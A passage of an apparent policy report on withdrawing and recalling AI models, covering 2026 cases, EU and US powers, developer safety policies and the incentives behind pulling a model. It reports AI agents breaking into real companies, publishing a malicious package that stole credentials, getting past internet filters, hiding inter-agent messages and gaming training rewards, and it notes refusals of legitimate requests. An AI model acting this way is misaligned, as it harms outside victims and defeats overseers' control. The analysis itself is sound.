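Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That is impressive for one technique, but it is weak evidence about variations that nobody has tried. The risk also depends on how often an attacker can try again. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker,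 and it has other defenses that look for patterns of misuse.

The patch made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Within days of the model's return, some users reported that it refused basic biology questions and had become more restricted in coding. Anthropic said it would try to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

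No one had agreed in advance what kind of jailbreak would justify pulling a model. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score very low on the first measure. A scale like this would help with the "preparation" stage that O'Brien and colleagues describe, at least for misuse. It would not cover a model that behaves badly without being prompted to.

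### GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, or a version of it, three times. The rollback of a flattering update in April 2025 met little resistance, because users had been complaining about the update and had been using the previous version until a few days earlier.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning users. It did so because it thought GPT-5 was better, not because anything in particular had gone wrong with GPT-4o. But many users disliked the new model's manner, and some were upset at losing a model they had talked to every day. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired it.

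OpenAI announced the retirement on January 29, 2026, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day. People protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse the decision. Businesses could keep using fixed versions of GPT-4o in their own software. OpenAI plans to retire the last of those on January 14, 2027, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), which compiles dates from developers' own lists. That would be about 17 months after the company first tried to remove the model from ChatGPT.

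GPT-4o seems to have become easier to withdraw once most people had chosen to move to something else. But the August reversal suggests that people can get attached to a model for much the same qualities that make it a poor guide. They missed its warmth, among other things, and that warmth was close to the flattery OpenAI had rolled back in April. Flattery, or anything else people enjoy, could make a faulty model harder to withdraw.

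We can't infer from the reversal that protest would have stopped a withdrawal made for safety. OpenAI had no safety reason to refuse in August, and restoring the model required only the chips to run an extra model. In April, when it did have a safety reason, it kept the older version in place.

### A model inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled a model built for long tasks from internal use, then restored it with monitoring. Withdrawing a model from staff should be much easier than withdrawing it from customers, because there are no contracts to break and no users to lose to rivals. Monitoring is also easier when the developer runs every copy and employs every user. Monitoring is a reasonable condition for restoring a model if the people or software watching can recognize bad behavior when it happens. It gives much less assurance against a model that behaves well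 while someone is watching.

### The order to stop using Claude

The US government's withdrawal of Claude is the only case in which users were ordered to give up a model they had already built a great deal around. The reason was a contract dispute, not a fault in the model.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal weapons that act without human control. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a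 "supply chain risk".

The civilian agencies moved quickly, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the government's shared AI platform that same Friday, and the government's personnel office also blocked access. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed on March 3, and by the end of that week the Treasury no longer had any Anthropic models. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on Monday told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". It would normally be better to do that before switching anything off. The record has more detail on how fast agencies acted than on what work they lost.

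The military was much more dependent on Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Claude was the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks and that officials widely considered it more capable than its rivals. In mid-February it was still the only model available on those networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available only on unclassified systems. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that an official had already conceded that a quick replacement would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government work.

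People who knew the systems gave very different estimates of how long replacement would take:

- Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* put the swap itself at minutes, but expected retraining the people who relied on Claude to take much longer.
- Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) thought it could take three months or more for the military to regain a comparably powerful tool on classified networks.
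- Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months, according to The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

These estimates cover different parts of the job, so they can all be right. Engineers can load a new model quickly, but getting permission to use it on secret data takes longer, and so does teaching analysts how it behaves.

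On May 1, nine weeks after the order, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The original six-month deadline passed on August 27. On September 10 Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, 220 days after the order and 39 days past the original deadline, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

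It isn't clear how far the replacement had got by September. Michael said that Maven, a platform run by the technology company Palantir that organizes satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, had moved off Claude "months ago". That seems to conflict with BBC reporting in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, in which several people familiar with the matter said that Claude was part of Maven and that the department was still using it for analysis and for operations against Iran in the week before October 5. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, took the long delay as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play".

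Officials and contractors involved in the switch say it went well. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as the replacements, along with models with public weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Both men had an interest in saying the switch went well, since Michael had a policy to defend and Palantir sells its platform partly on the promise that customers can change models when they like. They may still be right, since seven months is a long time in AI and the replacements were newer than the rivals that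 had been "just behind" in February.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever anyone thought of the dispute. Much like Tran's hospital, his department could order a system suspended but had nothing safe to use in its place. It bought alternatives only after the order, during a war that began the next day, and analysts went on using Claude throughout.

### Who could have switched Claude off

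Anthropic could not have withdrawn Claude from the military's systems the way it withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The California court found no evidence that the company could disable the model or change its behavior during military operations, which Michael had written it might try to do. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the copies in use. A monitoring tool on the government version gives prompts risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic can see neither the prompts nor the scores.

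That reassured the court, but it means the developer's part of the backstop was missing. If Anthropic had discovered that Claude was dangerously misaligned, it could only have warned the department and asked it to stop using the model. Patching the model would also have been slow. According to the court, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. Cloud providers and the department then test each new model before approving it for operational use. The department could presumably still have added filters around the existing model.

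### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27, the day the original phase-out was due to end, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing its views. It also held that the law behind one of the designations was meant for adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic was not one. It said the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

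On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. That law covers risks from "any person", so the government didn't have to show hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought it did, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the California ruling remained in place but the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

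Part of the appeals court's reasoning did concern the model's behavior. The majority accepted that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cited its earlier refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The California order gives more detail on what seems to be the same episode. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency, and nothing in the record suggests that it was unhappy with the result. If this was the same episode, people had already corrected the clearest example of a fault in the dispute while the model stayed in use.

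### One order, two speeds

The Claude order comes close to a natural experiment. The president told civilian agencies and the military to stop using the company's models on the same day and for the same reason. Agencies where Claude was one tool among several stopped using it in a day to about a week. The department that had built it into its intelligence systems took more than seven months.

That difference is consistent with dependence slowing withdrawal, but other factors may explain part of it. The military had a longer deadline from the start, and organizations tend to use the time they have. Its secret networks also require approvals that most offices don't need. The department kept using Claude in a war, so nobody in charge seems to have treated it as an immediate danger. If the department had found evidence that the model was sabotaging operations, it would probably have switched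 it off within a day and accepted the disruption. The 220 days are how long it took to replace Claude without giving up the work it did.

Fable 5, by contrast, was easy to withdraw. Anthropic ran the service and could cut everyone off, older Claude models were already running, and three days was too short for customers to have tuned other software to Fable 5's behavior. Pulling a model after a year of use would be harder, because Greenberg Traurig's list of things to check would be much longer and many customers would have stopped testing Opus 4.8.

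Nobody has had to pull a model urgently after many organizations had come to depend on it, and such a case would be the best test of whether withdrawal works as a backstop. The record is also biased toward success, because it includes only withdrawals that someone decided to attempt. If a developer found a serious fault but left the model running because withdrawal seemed too disruptive or expensive, the case might never become public.

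### Retirements since October 2026

The removals scheduled since October 2026 are mostly routine, with a newer model ready to take over. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on December 23, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. Some users were disappointed, including one who planned to cancel a subscription and another who called GPT-5.6 Sol the only model usable for cybersecurity research. OpenAI said it generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing power for newer ones.

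Under that rule, ChatGPT would normally keep about one older generation running, which would be too few for a fault like the goblins that had passed through several models.

Developers also differ in how they handle requests for retired models. According to TecAdmin, requests to most retired models fail, but from December 1 Google will automatically send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models. Rerouting keeps a customer's software working, much as the safe-fallback proposal recommended. But the customer may not notice that a different model is answering or that the answers have changed, whereas a failed request is hard to miss.

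Retirements give developers and customers regular practice at moving work between models. But the work almost always moves to a newer model, with weeks or months of notice, so retirements prepare them poorly for an emergency return to an older one.

### Faults that people could point to

None of these withdrawals tested hidden misalignment. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, Amazon's researchers could demonstrate their jailbreak, and newspapers reported the dispute over military use. In each case someone could say what was wrong, or at least what they objected to, and check whether it had stopped.

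A model with hidden misalignment would make each step harder. The government acted on Fable 5 within days because it had a report with a working example, while a developer with only a suspicion would have little to show customers who wanted the model back. Anthropic could leave Opus 4.8 running because nobody thought it was pursuing its own goals. If people had suspected that of Fable 5, they would have had to ask whether Opus 4.8 had the same problem. Before its return, Fable 5 passed a test of whether it blocked a known technique, which would not have been relevant to hidden misalignment.

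The table compares the withdrawals that affected users outside the developer.

| Case | Reason | Who decided | Time taken | Fallback | Resistance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | OpenAI | About 3 days to begin, 24 hours to finish | Previous version | Little | Previous version stayed |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | OpenAI | Immediate | GPT-5 | Strong protest from users | Back for paying users within days |
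| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Low use | OpenAI | About 2 weeks' notice | Newer models | Protest from a small group | Removal stood |
| Claude in civilian agencies, February 2026 | Contract dispute | President | A day to about a week | Left to the agencies | Lawsuit | Anthropic won most of its claims in August |
| Claude in the military, February 2026 | Contract dispute | President and defense secretary | 220 days | None ready on classified networks | Lawsuits, and continued use by staff | Replaced with several rivals' models |
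| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak | Commerce Department, with Anthropic extending the cutoff to all users | Same day | Opus 4.8 and other models | Anthropic objected but complied | Back after 19 days with a new classifier |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, December 2026 | Routine retirement | OpenAI | Date announced in advance | GPT-6.2 | Complaints from some users | Due on December 23 |

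## Who can order a model out of service, and whether they would

If a developer found a serious fault in a popular model and chose to keep it running, someone else would need the authority to order it out of service and the courage to use that authority. The European Union has had this power since August 2026 and has not publicly used it. The United States has no such general power, so the decision there is mostly the developer's.

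### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from *high-risk systems*, which are products that use AI in areas such as hiring, lending, policing and medical devices. The European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models directly, through its AI Office.

Its strongest power over them is in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the official text as of July 2026. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to do any of the following:

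- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if a formal evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger to the EU as a whole;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

On a plain reading, the Commission needs a prior evaluation only to demand that a developer reduce a risk, so it could seek a recall without one. That would save time in an emergency, but a developer would probably challenge in court a recall backed by little evidence.

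A developer that ignores a recall request faces a fine. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would cost the developer only the model's European sales. If those sales make up 5% of the developer's worldwide revenue, the maximum fine equals about seven months of them. A developer that cared only about money, and expected a single fine, would comply with a short recall but might defy a permanent one.

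The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than most people do. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, withdrawing an AI system means preventing further supply of it, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for organizations that already have it. These definitions cover systems, so they apply to models only by analogy. Withdrawing a hosted model would presumably stop new customers from signing up, and only a recall would cut off the hospitals and firms already using it. The Commission would therefore need a recall, the harsher measure, to end the harm from a model that people have built their work around.

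The AI Office can also settle for less than withdrawal. Before requesting anything, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This is sensible for a fault that people can test for. With hidden misalignment, it gives both sides a comfortable way to leave a suspect model running, because the commitment would amount to a patch that nobody could confirm had worked.

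AI Act Service Desk's *Article 20* requires providers of high-risk systems to act without waiting for an order. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it. A fault that the provider has no reason to suspect wouldn't trigger this duty.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act also hasn't taken effect yet. *Article 20* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the start dates as December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. That leaves out many of the systems that institutions have had the longest to build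 around, and gives their makers a reason to avoid large changes, which could include thorough repairs.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one to developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release, and the other to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

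The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but in October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests to the two American companies concerned the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

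In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

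By early December, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. Cornelißen reports that in September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The next step would be an evaluation, for which the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 92*). Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to use every step available, up to fines and removing models from the market.

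Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so the lack of a recall is little evidence yet of whether the Commission would order one. The incidents were also a poor test of its powers because they happened while the developers were testing their models, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. When journalists asked Regnier in September whether companies should stop developing unsafe models, he left that to the companies, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*.

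Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned outright the sale and use of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These systems are easy to order out of service because the law specifies the fault, anyone can check the output, and no hospital or bank depends on a "nudification" app.

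### What US authorities can do

No US federal statute gives an agency a general power to recall an AI model. In its two big interventions of 2026, the government relied on export controls for Fable 5 and on its position as a customer for Claude. Neither power would work well against a misaligned model used mostly by Americans. A developer that checked nationality at sign-up, for example, could obey an export order and keep serving its American users.

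The states have mostly passed laws about disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, finalized in 2026, is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law gives a state agency a recall power like the Commission's. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill requiring developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

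Both laws build on frameworks that developers wrote for themselves, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so a company that promised in its framework to withdraw dangerous models would take on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might find a fault that the company had missed or played down, but could not order the company to act on it.

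Congress might go further. On September 24, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A year-long violation would cost up to about $91 million, a small sum for a large AI company. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centers, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarizes. That may improve the chances of the Senate bill and of the House's kill-switch bill, although the president would still have to sign them.

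### What developers promise

For now, the developer usually decides whether to pull a model in the United States, and developers have become less willing to commit themselves in advance.

Anthropic made the clearest early promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI. Version 2.0, in October 2024, also covered models already in use. If Anthropic couldn't control a model's risk by other means, it would take the model out of service and use a less capable one until the protections were ready. The safe-fallback proposal had recommended a similar advance commitment to roll back.

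Anthropic then dropped the pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, is organized around a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the argument at length. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

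*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That goes a bit far, since Anthropic announced the change publicly and gave its reasons when it could have quietly ignored its policy. But the episode shows that a developer can rewrite a voluntary promise just when competition makes it hard to keep.

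OpenAI had already given itself similar discretion. In December 2023 its Preparedness Framework barred the company from releasing any model that it still rated above "medium" risk after adding safeguards. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to release more dangerous models if it judges their safeguards sufficient, and requires sufficient safeguards during development as well for models in the most dangerous category. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it would rewrite these rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

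Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, last substantially expanded in September 2025, requires a safety review before the company releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities, and before some large internal uses. The framework covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The February 2025 version warned that the company's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

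These policies mainly govern decisions about new models. A developer could follow its framework and still have no settled rule for a model that passed every check and has been used in hospitals for two years.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI's actions in August and September 2026 are better evidence of willingness than any policy. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

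On September 20 an agent in a training run got past the filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

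These were costly decisions, and no regulator had ordered them. They count against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop. However, OpenAI had unusually clear evidence. Its agents had attacked other companies, and reporters, lawmakers and regulators were asking about the attacks.

Shelving a release is also much easier than withdrawing a model. Nobody had arranged any work around GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving it disrupted no customers. None of these steps, as the press reported them, removed a model that the public was already using. The delay to OpenAI's products was also short, since GPT-6.2 is due to take over in ChatGPT in December.

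### Why a developer might leave a faulty model running

The argument that developers won't pull models is partly about who pays. Suppose a developer has reason to suspect a widely used model. Let p be the chance that leaving it in service leads to a disaster, H the harm that the disaster would do, s the share of the harm that the developer itself would pay for, through damages, fines and lost business, and C what it would lose by pulling the model. A developer that considered only its own money would pull the model when

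p > C / (sH)

If a disaster would do $50 billion of harm and withdrawing the model would cost $2 billion, a developer that had to pay for all the harm and the withdrawal would pull the model once the chance of disaster passed 4%. A developer that had to pay for the withdrawal but only a tenth of the harm would wait until the chance passed 40%. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is the main reason not to leave the decision entirely to developers.

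Wider use doesn't necessarily make the decision harder, because a model with twice as many users can also do twice as much harm. If the cost of pulling the model (C) and the harm (H) both double, the threshold stays at 40%. The threshold rises if the cost grows faster than the harm, which entrenchment would cause. It also rises if the developer's losses are capped. If the developer could never lose more than $5 billion, however large the disaster, doubling the use would double C to $4 billion and raise the threshold from 40% to 80%.

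Competition gives developers another reason not to withdraw a model, since customers who lose it may move to a competitor and stay there. Anthropic's argument about pausing also applies here, though less strongly, because a developer that rolls back to last year's model for a month can keep its researchers working on the next one. It loses sales but doesn't fall far behind in development. Virkkunen told reporters in October that competition was creating a clear danger of companies releasing products without enough testing. The same pressure would presumably discourage them from withdrawing a product.

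The evidence would also be ambiguous. With hidden misalignment, a developer might have only a few strange incidents among billions of ordinary conversations, and some of its staff would have good explanations for them. Even catching a model trying to escape might not lead the developer to withdraw it. *Catching AIs red-handed*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, describes no longer using the model as the simplest and most obvious response, but calls it only "plausible" that developers would adopt that policy.

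Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was more doubtful later in 2024, in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company that already uses AI for most of its research and catches one copy of its model trying to escape. Alarmed employees would want to shut the model down. Their colleagues could answer that the copy was probably imitating something in its training data, that the other copies were doing very valuable work, and that a competitor was not far behind. Each reply is reasonable enough that a company under pressure might accept it.

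Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* discusses how to reduce the danger if a developer knowingly keeps using a model that is *scheming*, or secretly working against its developer. It suggests that such a developer might at least spend far more on safety.

OpenAI's response in 2026 was better than Shlegeris feared. After catching its agents breaking out of their test environment, it stopped some of its work. But AI wasn't yet doing most of OpenAI's research, the condition that made the imagined company so reluctant. OpenAI had also restored the model it had pulled from internal use, after adding monitoring. If AI comes to do most of the work at these companies, they will depend on their own models more than almost any customer does.

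### Who pays for the withdrawal

More optimistic people reply that withdrawing one model means giving up far less than abandoning AI as a whole, and that developers have more to lose from a disaster than the pessimists allow. They mention liability, reputation and substitutes, each of which would make withdrawal more likely under the formula.

Liability, which is growing slowly, raises s, the share of the harm that the developer pays for. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people it injures can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. In the United States, the summer's incidents have already led to at least one lawsuit, over Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen told ECO that several states were investigating as well.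 But liability works best when a victim can show which model did the damage, and a model that hid its faults would make that difficult.

Reputation also raises s, but it can discourage withdrawal. A company that pulls a model publicly admits that it released something dangerous, whereas one that quietly adds a filter may attract no attention. Reputation can therefore be a reason to say nothing about a fault until outsiders know about it, at which point it becomes a good reason to act.

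Substitutes lower C, and they are the strongest part of the reply. If a tested older model kept most customers working, the developer in the example might lose $0.5 billion instead of $2 billion, and its threshold would fall from 40% to 10%. If the developer were also liable for half the harm, the threshold would fall to 2%. O'Brien and colleagues' advice to arrange fallbacks in advance therefore matters even to someone interested only in incentives.

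Whether a developer would withdraw a model depends partly on who makes the substitute. If customers move to an older model from the same developer, the company keeps the revenue. A rival's model makes the withdrawal easier for customers but more expensive for the developer, which may never get them back. In a market with many good, interchangeable models, society could do without any one of them, but each developer would have a strong reason not to withdraw its own.

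A regulator doesn't lose customers when it recalls a model, so it would find a recall easier in a market where customers can easily switch to a competitor, which is where a developer would find it hardest. But it would still have reason to hesitate, since it would be blamed if the recall disrupted hospitals and would get little credit for preventing a disaster. The FAA had clear legal power to ground the 737 MAX but did so only after a second crash.

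## What removing a model does not undo, and whether a model would resist

When a regulator orders a faulty model out of service and a sound replacement takes over its work, the faulty model can do no more harm, but the harm it has already done remains. The regulator also assumes that the model won't interfere with its own removal. Incidents in 2026 showed how much a model can leave behind, while the evidence on interference comes mostly from experiments.

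### A package that was online for an hour

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 stored runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test required a model to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm involved in the tests had left the connection open. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

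In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, expecting a fictional company to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. The package sent out that company's passwords and access keys, and Claude used them to get further into its systems.

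Removing the package didn't make the stolen credentials secret again, and withdrawing Mythos 5 wouldn't have either. Only the company could fix that, by replacing them, and it first had to learn of the theft. Anthropic notified the affected organizations on July 27. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for most of the incidents, but less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which took credentials from another company and reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. The model eventually recognized in all four of those runs that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason in any of them.

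### Nine days to find the right model

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it had removed the intruder but still didn't know which model was behind the attack (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The next day OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems started a separate investigation. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, so the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21.

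Finding out whose agents were responsible therefore took nine days from the first break-in. During that time, nobody could have known which model to withdraw, and on July 19 agents were still gaining new access inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On June 27, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and staff traced it to the cybersecurity tests, but the people on call advised that the tests didn't need to stop.

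Removing the model took almost as long as identifying it. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on that family of research models. On July 25 it stopped training and using models derived from the main one, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version that was little used. Only a small number of OpenAI staff had ever worked with the main model, so finding every copy and descendant of a model that thousands of businesses used would presumably take longer.

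### What one model left for another

The agents had also left stored keys and code from the earlier break-in inside OpenAI. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found these files and used them to regain administrator access to the service that supplied the agents with software. Withdrawing the first model on July 18 would not have prevented this, because the second model needed only the files.

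The clean-up had already failed once, in a different way. Earlier in the summer, agents that were supposed to work separately had used a shared software service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, rebuilt it, and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages and were back on the internet. OpenAI notes that the agents that set up the new message board had been trained while the old one was in use.

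Training had also rewarded some of this conduct. OpenAI later found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs behind the main model, partly because they sometimes earned a high score. Rebuilding the service couldn't remove that habit from the weights, and the keys would have stayed in the service even if the weights had been replaced. A habit can also pass to later models through graders and training examples, as the goblins did.

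These agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. In tests after the incident, the company found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could cut the rate of attacks on surrounding systems to less than a hundredth. A public model therefore seems much less likely to cause damage on this scale in any one task, although public models carry out far more tasks.

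### Code and decisions

A model in ordinary use leaves behind much work that people don't usually think of as damage. The code it wrote keeps running after the model is removed, and programmers may have copied it into other products. A security hole in that code has no noticeable effect until someone exploits it.

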